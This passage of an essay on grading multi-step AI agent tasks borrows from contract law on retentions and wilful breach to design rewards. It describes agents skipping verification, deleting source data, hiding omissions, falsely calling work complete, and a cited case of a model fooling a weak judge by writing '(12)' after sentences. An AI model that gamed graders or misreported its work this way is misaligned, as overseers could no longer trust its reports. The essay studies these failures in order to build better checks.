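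Builders respond to smaller sums partly because they have more to lose. A builder who walks away may still owe damages, and the money held back is his own. Even so, RICS, the surveyors' professional body, says that retention funds are often too small to cover the repairs. Another part of the FAR, *Progress payments under construction contracts*, warns officials not to use retainage in place of good contract management.

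The British government now wants to ban retentions. According to Gowling WLG's *The Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), speakers in the House of Lords said that clients pay back about 65% of retentions late and never pay back almost 25%, for example because a company further up the chain has become insolvent. Clarke Willmott's *The Retention Ban* (2026) reports that the ban would take effect in 2030 at the earliest and that the bill had reached its second reading in the House of Commons by November 2026. Some developers object, and one told Inside Housing, in *Late payment crackdown laws introduced to House of Lords in ‘step forward’*, that small firms often have no other real way to get defects fixed.

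The main complaints concern cash flow and insolvency, which don't affect an agent in training. The bill would still allow staged payments, so British courts may have to decide which payments are genuinely staged and which are retentions under another name. A training designer can ignore the distinction and set the rewards for the three stages at 37.5, 22.5 and 40 from the start.

The order of the work matters, however, because the holdback raises the reward for whatever comes last. In the migration, that is the check, the part with the highest cost. If the check came up in the second episode and only the small parts were left for the third, the check would earn 15 points at a cost of 30. The agent in the second episode would then leave it for the third, when there might not be time to do it.

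### Hidden defects

Holding back points for the episode that finishes the work doesn't stop the agent from deleting the originals in the first episode. The agent nets 32.5 points in that episode if it deletes them and 22.5 if it keeps them, because the first episode never receives the held-back points either way.

Building contracts have separate terms for hidden defects. The second half of a British retention covers faults that appear after completion. Under the FAR clause, a builder who discovers that the government has paid for defective work must report it, and owes interest on the money until he corrects the work or deducts the amount from a later bill.

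A designer could similarly delay part of the first episode's 37.5 points until Friday, and award it only if the originals still exist and the records are intact. The delayed part has to be more than 10 points, which is what the agent saves in the first episode by deleting the originals. If the grader finds such damage only half the time, the delayed part has to be more than 20. The award should depend on the state of the records and not on whether the agent did the check in the third episode, so that careful work in the first episode doesn't lose points because of a later choice. The training program also has to keep the first episode's attempts until Friday, which is easier in a simulated office where Friday arrives within minutes.

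A better measure of progress would help too. Grześ reports that the best potential for a state is its actual value, meaning the most reward the agent can still expect from there. If the move in the first episode deletes the originals, the agent can no longer keep its promise. Under pass-or-fail grading, the value of the migration is then zero, so the first episode would get no reward even though the agent has done half the work by weight. This works only if the grader notices the deletion at the time.

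### Inherited faults

Training may also penalize a late episode for mistakes made in an early one. Suppose the training program runs eight attempts at the whole job, and in some of them the agent deletes the originals in the first episode. In the third episode of those attempts, the agent finds nothing to compare, tells the customer so, and gets no points. In the other attempts, it does the check and gets 40 points. If the program compares all eight, it discourages the agent from telling the customer about the problem, although the agent had no better option in the third episode.

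*Memory-R2* (2026) describes this problem in agents that carry notes from one session to the next. Each attempt builds up a different memory, so later sessions start from different positions and their rewards can't be compared fairly. The method still compares whole sequences, but it also picks some sessions at random, reruns each several times from the same saved memory, and compares the reruns with each other. For the migration, the designer would save the state of both systems on Friday morning and run the third episode eight times from there. This is feasible in a simulation but not with a customer's live records, which can't be restored to their Friday state for each run.

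*Uni-Mem* (2026) instead checks whether the later stage could have succeeded. It trains an agent first to build a store of information and then to retrieve answers from it. A failed retrieval counts against the agent only if the store contained enough information for a correct answer. Otherwise, the method attributes the failure to the building stage and leaves the retrieval out of the training update.

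A grader of promises could apply the same test by finding out whether the originals still existed when the third episode began. If they didn't, it would drop the third episode's result and mark down the first. It should use the systems' saved state for this, because an agent that skipped the check could otherwise blame an earlier episode. Both methods come from work on memory, where a stored fact is either there or missing. It may be harder to establish what condition one episode leaves a customer's office in for the next.

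### Starting jobs instead of finishing them

The 25% holdback gives each stage of a single migration a positive net reward, but an agent with several customers can choose between jobs. If each episode has time for one stage, starting a new migration nets 22.5 points and finishing an old one nets 10. The agent would keep moving records for new customers and leave more and more migrations unchecked.

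Holding back 35% would raise the value of finishing to 18 points and lower the value of starting to 17.5. But the second stage would then net only 12.5, so the agent would still start new jobs and never reach the check. With a uniform rate, the designer would have to hold back more than 60% to make every later stage worth more than a new start, and at two thirds the guide would no longer be worth the effort.

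Holding back more from the first stage than from the second works better. If the designer holds back 22 of the 50 points for the move and 4 of the 30 for the guide and the notice, the agent earns 28, 26 and 46 points for the three stages, or 13, 19 and 16 after costs. Continuing an open job then always earns more than starting another. To set these numbers, the designer has to know roughly what each stage costs the agent. If the costs are unknown or change from week to week, the designer can limit how many promises the agent may have open at once, which is cruder but doesn't depend on cost estimates.

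## Telling a deliberate omission from an honest shortfall

Suppose two agents both leave the customer with unchecked records. One tried to run the comparison on Friday, but the old system kept failing. The other could have run it but worked on its own task instead. The customer has lost the same thing, so each agent has completed 80 of the 100 points by weight. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a promisor should pay more for a deliberate failure.

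### How courts treat a wilful breach

California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 312. Substantial Performance* (2025), requires a contractor who claims the price for incomplete work to prove that he made a good-faith effort to comply with the contract and that the customer received essentially what it called for. Decisions quoted in the instruction also require that he did not wilfully depart from the terms. Under that test, the supermarket builder who angrily left out a $300 cover could lose his claim to the balance, which the Restatement would let him recover.

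A wilful breach can also increase the damages. In *Groves v. John Wunder Co* (1939), a Minnesota Supreme Court case, a company had leased 24 acres near Minneapolis to dig out sand and gravel, and had promised to leave the land at a uniform grade. It took only the best gravel and deliberately left the ground uneven. Finishing the job would have cost more than $60,000, because 288,495 cubic yards of earth had to be moved, but the land would then have been worth only $12,160.

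The trial judge awarded the lower figure plus interest. The Supreme Court of Minnesota ordered a new trial because it thought this "handsomely rewards bad faith", and held that the owner was entitled to the cost of the work. It is hard to tell how much the company's intent mattered, since the court added that cost is also the usual measure for repairable defects left in good faith. Two justices dissented and two took no part.

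Occidental College's *Liability for damages resulting from breach of contract*, a teaching handout, pairs the case with *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal*, in which a mining company failed to restore a farm. Restoring it would have cost $29,000 and added $300 to the farm's value. The Oklahoma court awarded the owners only the $300.

### Breach as an option

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1897 that a contractual duty is only a prediction that whoever breaks the contract will have to pay damages. Posner builds on this in *Fault in American Contract Law* by treating a contract as an option to perform or pay. In his view, a promisor who pays has done nothing wrong, even if he broke the contract because someone else offered him more.

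Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, gives the example of a seller who agrees to make goods for $10 a unit. Each unit costs him $8 to make, and the buyer expects a $2 profit on it. Someone else then offers $13. If the seller accepts, he earns $5, pays the buyer $2 in damages for the lost profit and keeps $3, a dollar more than he would have made by performing. The buyer is no worse off. If the new offer were $11, the seller would keep only $1 after paying damages, so he would perform. Having to pay damages leads him to breach only when someone else values the goods more than the buyer does. Klass notes that few economists still defend the theory of efficient breach in this simple form.

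The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects efficient breach. As Parisi, Porat and Bix explain in *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (2024), she holds that a contract creates a moral duty as well as a legal one, and that a law permitting such breaches encourages people to violate the moral one.

Many people seem to share some of her unease. Parisi and colleagues describe an experiment in which two parties could cancel a contract only by agreement, and cancelling always increased their joint earnings by the same amount. People were more willing to negotiate with a partner who wanted to avoid a loss than with one who wanted a gain. When they did release a partner who wanted a gain, they took a larger share of the benefit. American law has moved in the same direction. Since 2011, a Restatement on restitution has supported taking away the profit from some deliberate breaches.

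Posner's theory might justify the agent's decision to skip the check, but only if the agent compensated the customer. The check was worth 20 points to the customer, and doing it would have lost the agent 30 on its own task, which may be valuable to somebody else. But the agent did not compensate the customer, and Posner accepts that a court may order performance when damages are unavailable, because nobody would have agreed to a promise of "performance or nothing".

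Posner also worries that a promisor who needs permission to break a contract will face expensive bargaining. But an agent can message the customer to ask whether it may skip the check. If he agrees, he has released the agent and the check comes off the grading sheet. An agent with a good reason to leave something out therefore has an honest way to do it, which weakens the case for letting it decide alone.

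### What a deliberate omission reveals

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2009), in *An Information Theory of Willful Breach*, give an economic reason to penalize intent. Someone who willfully breaks one contract is more likely than average to have cut corners elsewhere without being caught, and higher damages make him pay for that probable misconduct.

A deliberate omission can be strong evidence that an agent tends to cut corners. Suppose one in ten versions of an agent is a corner-cutter that deliberately skips a laborious part of a task half the time, while the other versions do so 2% of the time. A version that deliberately skips such a part then has a 74% chance of being a corner-cutter. An honest failure leaves the chance at 10% if every version fails honestly at the same rate.

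The inference is more useful for deciding which version to inspect or deploy than for setting the reward of a particular attempt. If the designer takes points off a migration because the agent probably neglected another customer last week, training discourages whatever the agent did in the migration, including the parts it did well. It makes more sense to inspect the other customer's job.

Craswell (2009) argues in *When Is a Willful Breach "Willful"?* that we have to choose the definition of a wilful breach and the size of the penalty together. The penalty can be as high as we like if the definition covers only breaches that nobody would want, but it has to be limited if the definition also covers some breaches that leave people better off overall.

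A grader could count as deliberate any part that the agent could have done but chose to leave out. This definition covers an agent that skips the check when doing it would lose 90 points, and the designer may prefer that agent to one that abandons the whole migration. An extra penalty of 10 points is safe under this definition, but one of 100 would cause the same collapse as pass-or-fail grading. If the grader instead counts only omissions that the agent hid from the customer, the designer can penalize them much more heavily, because no customer benefits from them.

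Thel and Siegelman (2009), in *Willfulness Versus Expectation*, define wilful breaches as those that the parties implicitly agreed would not happen. They argue that the remedy should remove any incentive to commit such a breach. A grader can apply this definition without examining the agent's motives. If the customer said that he would send invoices from the new system on Monday, both sides presumably understood that the agent would not drop the check to get on with other work, but they may have had no such understanding about a breakdown that made the check take ten times as long.

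### When most omissions go unnoticed

A deduction can remove the incentive only if the grader finds the omission. If skipping a part saves the agent c points and the grader finds a share q of such omissions, the deduction at which the agent is indifferent is

d = c / q

Skipping the check saves 30 points. If the grader finds one omission in four, a deduction of 30 takes away only 7.5 points on average, and the agent still gains 22.5 by skipping. The deduction has to reach 120, four times the saving, just to break even:

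| Share of omissions found | Deduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| All | 30 |
| Half | 60 |
| A quarter | 120 |
| One in ten | 300 |

Pass-or-fail grading also has this problem, because it can deduct at most 100 points. If the grader finds one omission in four, an agent that skips the check scores 75 on average and nets 53, compared with 48 for doing the whole job. Pass-or-fail grading deters omissions only if the grader finds more than 30% of them.

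A surcharge for intent is even harder to rely on, because the grader has to find the omission and then recognise it as deliberate. If the grader finds a quarter of the omissions and recognises half of those as deliberate, then with an ordinary deduction of 30, the surcharge would have to be 180 to break even.

Large, rare penalties also make training noisy. If all eight attempts skip the check and the grader catches two, the training program makes those two less likely and the other six more likely, although all eight made the same omission. It is usually better to catch a larger share of omissions. For the migration, the grader could look for a comparison log in every attempt.

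### How language models advise on breach

Language models differ widely on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and damages would fully compensate the other side. Rizner and Krzus (2025) put this question to models in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, and Rizner's summary of the same title covers 158,388 decisions by five models. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

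All five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so the differences between them probably reflect what each considers acceptable.

Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance made the models advise breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average and by 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. Rizner cites earlier experiments in which people reacted the same way and seemed to treat the stated sum as permission. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of advising breach by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left GPT-5 at 100%.

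This is weak evidence about how an agent treats its own promises. The models were advising someone else about a contract that guaranteed compensation, and they lost nothing by recommending performance. The models date from 2025, and the results come from a working paper rather than a training experiment. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses a more relevant setting, in which newer models negotiate and carry out contracts as supplier or customer.

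The effect of the damages clause still suggests keeping the deduction out of the agent's instructions. A designer who writes "a missing check loses 30 points" there may make skipping the check look permitted. The designer can apply the deduction without announcing it, although an agent may learn about it from training anyway.

### Four questions for the grader

Since a grader can't observe intent directly, it has to work from what happened:

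1. Could the agent have done the part? The grader checks whether the originals still existed, whether the agent had access to both systems, and whether there was enough time.
2. Did the agent know that it owed the part? The promise may have been in its instructions, or in a record that it could have opened. An agent shouldn't benefit from never opening the record on busy days, just as Judge McLaughlin refused to excuse gross neglect over Kent's pipe.
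3. What did it do instead? Several failed attempts to open the old system point to an honest shortfall, while uninterrupted work on the agent's own task points to a choice.
4. What did it tell the customer, and when? A message on Thursday gives him time to find someone else. A message on Friday that calls the migration "complete" misleads him.

The grader should check the agent's final answer against its log. Tang and colleagues cite recent studies in which agents claimed to have finished more work than they had and wrote reports that did not match their logs.

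Logs won't always show whether an agent skipped a check on purpose. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American think tank AEI, warns that logs and a model's explanations may not meet legal standards of proof, and that the partly random behaviour of AI systems blurs the line between intentional and accidental. Unlike a court, however, a designer can rerun the same scenario many times and change only the reward for the agent's own task. If the agent does the check in nine runs out of ten when that reward is low, but in only two out of ten when it is high, the omissions follow the incentive. That is enough to treat them as deliberate for training, whatever the agent was thinking. The test can miss an agent that has learned to skip checks regardless of the reward.

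The designer also has to decide how many points to deduct for an honest shortfall. Suppose the grader deducts 30 points for any missing check and 10 more if the omission was deliberate. An agent that skips the check nets 38 points after subtracting its effort. An agent that puts in the full 52 points of effort and fails scores 70 and nets 18. Trying is therefore the better choice only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

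Until the grader can recognise token efforts, it should deduct the same basic amount for honest and deliberate failures, and only the surcharge should depend on intent. If honest failures lost less, an agent could open the old system once, using 2 points, and report that the check had failed. If the grader believed it and deducted only 20 points, the agent would net 56, more than the 48 it would get for the whole job. With a deduction of 30, it would net 46. An agent that doubts it can finish the check should tell the customer early and ask to be released.

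### Why the agent's reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader could look there for a decision to skip the check. Finding one is good evidence of intent, but the agent may have chosen to skip the check even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* used a language model to rate the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model had departed from its announced move. The five-level scale ran from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about the deviation. Most of the models usually broke their announcements without acknowledging it. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises. *When Agents Lie* (2026) addresses this by letting agents make their own promises and plan privately before they act.

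Penalizing admitted intent would make the reasoning even less useful. Suppose an agent skips the check in four attempts but admits it in its reasoning in only two, and the grader applies the extra 10-point penalty only to those two. They score 60 and the other two score 70, so the average is 65. The attempts with an admission have an advantage of −5 and those without one have +5. Since the work was the same in all four, training would reward only leaving the admission out.

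In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI note that a model's reasoning is normally under no pressure except to help with the task. A grader that deducts points for what the reasoning contains removes that advantage. The grader can still use the reasoning to choose which attempts to inspect, as long as it bases any deduction on what the inspection finds.

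### Credit for an honest report

Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that skips the check and tells the customer gets zero. An agent that skips it and says nothing gets zero if the grader notices and 100 if the grader doesn't. Hiding the omission can therefore raise the agent's score but never lower it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the same problem in tests of knowledge. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model scores highest by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for saying so.

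They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a level of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

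A grader could apply this scoring rule to an agent that has compared the records but isn't sure it covered them all. If the required confidence level is 90% and the agent is 80% sure, claiming a complete check scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the agent scores better by reporting its doubt. Kalai and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical argument, not a training run. The argument applies to a model that knows the rule and can judge its own confidence.

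*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own failures. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that lists everything the answer was supposed to do, states whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

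In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of failures that the model didn't confess must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess nearly 9% of those failures.

In another experiment, the researchers used a weak judge to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, which the judge couldn't count reliably. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. During training, its main answers became more deceptive but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of these failures.

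Barak and colleagues think this is because an honest confession is easier to write, and easier for a judge to verify, than a convincing lie. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, honesty still scores better as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. They compare the method to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it gained.

Confessions show what the model did more reliably than why it did it. In a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms, training appeared to make the confessions worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying it wanted to avoid a high score. In the original study, most unconfessed failures happened because the model was confused. An agent that knowingly skipped the check would therefore probably admit it, while one that wrongly believed its comparison was complete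 would not. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and neither study tested promises.

### Adding the report to the score or keeping it separate

A designer could instead add credit for an honest report to the score for the work. If only admissions earned this credit, the agent could use it to offset the points lost by the omission. Even if the grader found every missing check, 15 points for admitting one would raise the agent's net from 38 to 53, compared with 48 for doing the whole job. The credit should therefore go to every accurate report, including a report that everything is done.

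Suppose the grader finds only a quarter of hidden omissions and takes 40 points when it finds or hears of one. These are the average net rewards:

| Credit for the report | Whole job, reported | Check skipped and admitted | Check skipped and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 38 | 68 |
| 15 points for any accurate report | 63 | 53 | 79.25 |
| 130 points for any accurate report | 178 | 168 | 165.5 |
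| Scored separately, as OpenAI does | 48 | 68 | 68 |

If an honest report earns 130 points, the agent does the whole job and reports it honestly, but the report is worth more than the work. If the grader found four in five hidden omissions, slightly more than 10 points would be enough to make admitting an omission better for the agent than hiding it.

With separate scoring, an agent that skipped the check does better by admitting it at any detection rate in the table's range, because the admission loses no points and earns a better separate score. But separate scoring doesn't make the agent do the check. The agent's net score for the work is 68 whether or not it admits skipping the check.

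The better method depends on how many omissions the grader can detect. If logs reveal most of them, the designer can add a small credit for accurate reports to the main score. If not, the designer can score confessions separately and use them to find out which omissions the grader misses. Better inspection in later training runs can then keep those omissions from raising the agent's score.

With either method, the designer still needs to consider what the agent tells the customer. OpenAI found that its model sometimes confessed to something it had concealed in its main answer. A private confession doesn't warn a customer who is about to send invoices, so falsely saying in the closing message that the work is complete should still lower the main score.

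### Putting the omission right

An honest report is most useful when someone can still do the missing work. Suppose the agent tells the customer on Friday that the check isn't done, completes it on Monday and loses only 5 points for the delay. If the check takes the same effort on Monday, the agent nets 43 points, which is less than it would get for finishing on time but more than the 38 for leaving the check undone.

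However, the check may take less effort on Monday. If the agent has finished its own task by then and the check takes only 10 points of effort, finishing late nets 63 points, so the agent would always wait. The deduction for delay would have to exceed 20 points to prevent that. If waiting does the customer no harm, the agent can ask him for an extension, and if he agrees, the grader doesn't need to deduct anything.

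A check should earn less if the agent completes it only after the grader catches the omission. If the grader catches a quarter of omissions and deducts only 5 points for a late check, an agent can skip every check, complete only those it is caught skipping, and net about 69 points on average. A late check should still earn some credit, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to finish and the customer would still have unchecked records. The designer could deduct 130 points for a hidden omission and return 35 once the agent completes the check. Finishing would then gain the agent 5 points after its effort, while waiting to be caught would net just under 47, slightly less than doing the whole job on time.

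## Allowing for the judge's errors and reporting the result

Most of the calculations so far assume that the judge is right about every part. Suppose instead that a promise has ten equally weighted parts and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. An agent that does all ten parts then has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of passing every check. Under pass-or-fail grading, it scores zero about 40% of the time despite keeping its promise. Under partial credit, its average score is 95%.

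### How a judge's mistakes add up

The same judge gives these average scores to jobs with different numbers of parts done:

| Parts done | Pass-or-fail | Threshold at 80 | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 99 | 95 |
| 9 | 3 | 93 | 86 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 69 | 77 |
| 7 | Below 0.1 | 10 | 68 |

An agent that does exactly eight parts meets the bar but loses the whole reward 31% of the time, while an agent that does seven gets the full score 10% of the time. These errors give the agent some reason to go past the bar, because a ninth part adds 24 points on average, when it would add nothing with a perfect judge.

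To see how errors change incentives, let h be the chance that the judge passes a part the agent did, and f the chance that it passes a part the agent left out. Under partial credit, doing a part of weight w raises the expected score by

w × (h − f)

and under pass-or-fail grading, doing the last of n parts raises it by

100 × hⁿ⁻¹ × (h − f)

With the judge above, the tenth part is worth 9 points instead of 10 under partial credit, and about 57 instead of 100 under pass-or-fail grading.

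Many judges err mostly in one direction. A strict judge that fails 10% of finished parts and never passes a missing one would reject 65% of complete ten-part jobs under pass-or-fail grading. A lenient judge might pass every finished part and 30% of missing ones. Under pass-or-fail grading, it would pass a ten-part job with three parts missing only 3% of the time, because it would have to make three mistakes. With a threshold of 80, one mistake is enough, and the same job would get the full score 66% of the time.

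Under partial credit, a lenient judge reduces what the agent gains from honest work. In the migration, updating the guide earns 15 points and takes effort worth 5. If the judge passes more than two thirds of the guides the agent never updated, the agent does better by leaving the guide alone.

The errors may not be independent, either. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts for each response on each criterion, and on average only 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the consensus. A judge that consistent will probably repeat its mistakes. If it never recognises the log format that the agent uses for the check, pass-or-fail grading gives every attempt zero, even when the migration is complete. Partial credit loses only the information about the check.

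### How often judges agree with people

Recent measurements suggest that 95% is optimistic. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no criteria. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, compared a judge with two reviewers on 200 criteria. The judge agreed with one reviewer 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%, while the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a stated rule. It agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

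Some of the disagreement is therefore between reasonable readers, and the judge isn't always wrong. But if a judge really did fail 11% of finished parts, a finished ten-part job would pass all ten checks only 31% of the time.

The overall rate also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The judge in *BLUEX v2* mostly erred by passing answers that people failed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges were far too strict. They agreed with people on 89 to 98% of the criteria that people marked as unmet, but on only 22 to 49% of those that people marked as met. Even at 49%, an agent that completed all four parts of the migration would pass all four checks only about 6% of the time.

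### Agreeing on "partly done"

The researchers in that study suspect that the judges and the people had different ideas about partial fulfilment. Other studies also find that judges and people disagree most about partial fulfilment. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, compared yes-or-no grading of research reports with a scale that added a "partial" level. They measured the judges' agreement with people by macro F1, which weights each label equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. Macro F1 was about 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is more often wrong with three labels than with two.

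*AuthTrace* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 3, and most disagreements between judge and annotator were about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. They agreed 82% of the time on the simpler question of whether the answer was correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives two examples of answers that two of three people placed at the top level but all five judges called "Partially accurate".

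Computing partial credit from yes-or-no findings is safer than asking a judge how fully the agent did something. If the agent compared 9,000 of 10,000 records, a program can count them, and the designer can decide in advance how much credit to give for checking nine tenths of the records.

Political scientists face the same problem with election pledges, which they usually sort into fulfilled, partly fulfilled and unfulfilled. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They counted only commitments detailed enough to test, and recoded some older data to fit a common definition. Petry and Duval, who studied Canadian parties, warn that subjective judgments about what counts as a pledge or as keeping one can make the results unreliable.

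The first of those judgments matters as much as the second. Thomson and colleagues cite a survey in which more people disagreed than agreed, in 31 of 33 countries, that members of parliament try to keep their promises. Yet governing parties mostly keep a large share of their pledges. Mueller, in a doctoral thesis, attributes this gap partly to the public and scholars having different ideas of what an election pledge is. A customer and a grader can similarly disagree about what the agent promised, and they need to agree on the list of parts because a more accurate judge would not settle that disagreement.

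### Programs, second judges and audits

The designer can replace the judge with a program for some parts. A program can count the records in both systems, confirm that a comparison log covers all of them, and match the messages sent against the staff list. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but someone has to write it, and it may reject good work that the programmer didn't foresee.

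Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded (10.7% of runs) or because the task was broken (4.7%). One broken task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. They found no errors in 24 runs where programs checked fields in a business database, but 5 errors in 23 runs from WebArena, whose checks include matching the text of answers. The sample included only recorded failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often the benchmarks passed bad work.

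Checking text with a program can be even less reliable. Jia (2026), in *NeuroState-Bench*, had two people review 193 decisions by an automatic answer matcher. The reviewers confirmed all 97 of its passes but overturned 45 of its 96 fails and could not settle another 15. For the migration, a program is therefore good for checking whether every record arrived but poor for checking whether the user guide matches the new system.

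A second judge can help with the guide. Suppose a part fails only if two judges with independent 5% error rates both fail it. A complete ten-part job then passes 98% of the time instead of 60%. But a job with one part missing also passes more often, 10% of the time instead of 3%, because only one judge has to pass the missing part by mistake. The benefit shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge also fails half of the parts that the first one wrongly fails, a complete job passes only 78% of the time.

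A second judge should ideally come from a different family of models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different families can match human ratings better than one large judge. It also cites a study of two small judges that were highly consistent but agreed only weakly with people, so asking the same judge twice is a poor substitute.

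The time a second judge adds depends on which findings it reviews. In the experiments of Yazdani and colleagues, halving the number of criteria judged cut judging time by about 49% and the whole training step by 24 to 29%, so judging took up roughly half of each step. A second judge that reread everything afterwards would therefore lengthen training by about half. If it reread only failed parts, it would reread, on average, one part for every two complete ten-part jobs, but it would catch only the errors where the first judge was too strict. To catch lenient errors, it would have to reread passes, which are far more numerous, so the designer might limit this to parts that are essential or take a lot of work. Under threshold grading, it could reread only jobs where changing one finding would move the score across the threshold.

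Human review is the most expensive option. Dong and colleagues had two language models review all 150 runs, and the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed. An audit on that scale is affordable for a benchmark but not for every attempt in training.

Even a small audit can correct a published average. If the judge reports that the agent did a share r of the parts, the estimated true share is

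(r − f) / (h − f)

Suppose an audit finds that the judge passes 98% of finished parts and 38% of missing ones. If the judge passes 80% of all parts, the share actually finished is (0.80 − 0.38) / (0.98 − 0.38), or 70%. The audit needs enough missing parts to estimate f, the rate at which the judge passes them. With only 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 51%. The formula corrects an average over many promises but doesn't identify which ones the judge got wrong.

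### Full completions and partial scores

Once the findings are as accurate as the budget allows, someone still has to choose which numbers to publish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, gives two for each model. One is the share of tasks completed in full. The other is the average partial score, which gives credit for individual checkpoints, about 27 per task. These were the results for three models that could combine several actions in one step:

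| Model | Completed in full | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 comes third by full completions and second by partial score, where it barely leads Opus 4.7. Newer models have since appeared, but the table still shows how much a single score can leave out. Someone who read only the partial scores would expect these agents to finish about half their work, but even the best one left roughly four in five tasks incomplete. The researchers say that agents often lost track of constraints and skipped verification, as the migration agent did.

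A judge that is right 95% of the time on each of 27 checkpoints would pass only 25% of perfect performances. *OSWorld 2.0* uses programs for most of its grading, and language models decide 11.5% of the total score. Before using a judge's instructions, the researchers test them on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. They also audit the tasks for checks that fail correct results or pass wrong ones. For example, if a task asks for a walking route, a check that looked only at the stops could give credit for a driving route.

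Two groups can use the same benchmark and still report figures that are hard to compare. *RSIAgent* (2026) used 82 of the benchmark's tasks and counted one as zero because its setup had failed and it had no valid score. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the benchmark's evaluator ran on the same model configuration as the agent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so readers need to know which model was the judge.

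### What commitment benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks use the word "commitment", though neither tests promises that an agent chose to make. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCP-Bench, in which a model narrates an interactive story based on a film. The commitments are plot rules, such as a goal that the player must reach or an event that must come before another. A second model plays a character from the film and tries to break the story. After each turn, a judge looks for contradictions, and the run ends when a second check confirms one.

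The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 20 turns without failing in 42% of runs. This figure differs from the share of commitments it kept, because a run also ends if the narrator contradicts an established fact or ignores the player's action, and most plot goals are still open after 20 turns. By the end of its runs, GPT-5.2 had satisfied only 11.2% of the commitments, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had satisfied 13.4% in runs that were less than half as long on average. A model can avoid failing for longer by advancing the story more slowly.

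The results varied with the judge. Three judges audited GPT-4o-mini and found broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41% of runs. Two of them found no conflict in five runs out of 100, and the third found at least one conflict in every run. Human experts reviewed 100 final results for the same model and disputed only four, all of them alleged contradictions of fact.

Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini cut the share of runs with broken commitments from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player from 13% to 38%. Reporting only broken commitments would have made the memory system look like a great success.

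In *NeuroState-Bench*, the commitments are constraints within a task. For instance, a dispatcher has to keep to the original rules for choosing a courier after a misleading note suggests a different courier. The benchmark scores the final answer and includes separate side questions about which rules still apply. In the courier task, one small model named the right courier but answered every side question wrongly. When Jia ranked 32 combinations of model and supporting software by "commitment integrity" instead of task success, 31 changed rank. The matcher wrongly failed many answers, which affects the exact integrity scores, but 30 or 31 combinations still changed rank after corrections for the audited errors.

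### Counting work that breaks the rules

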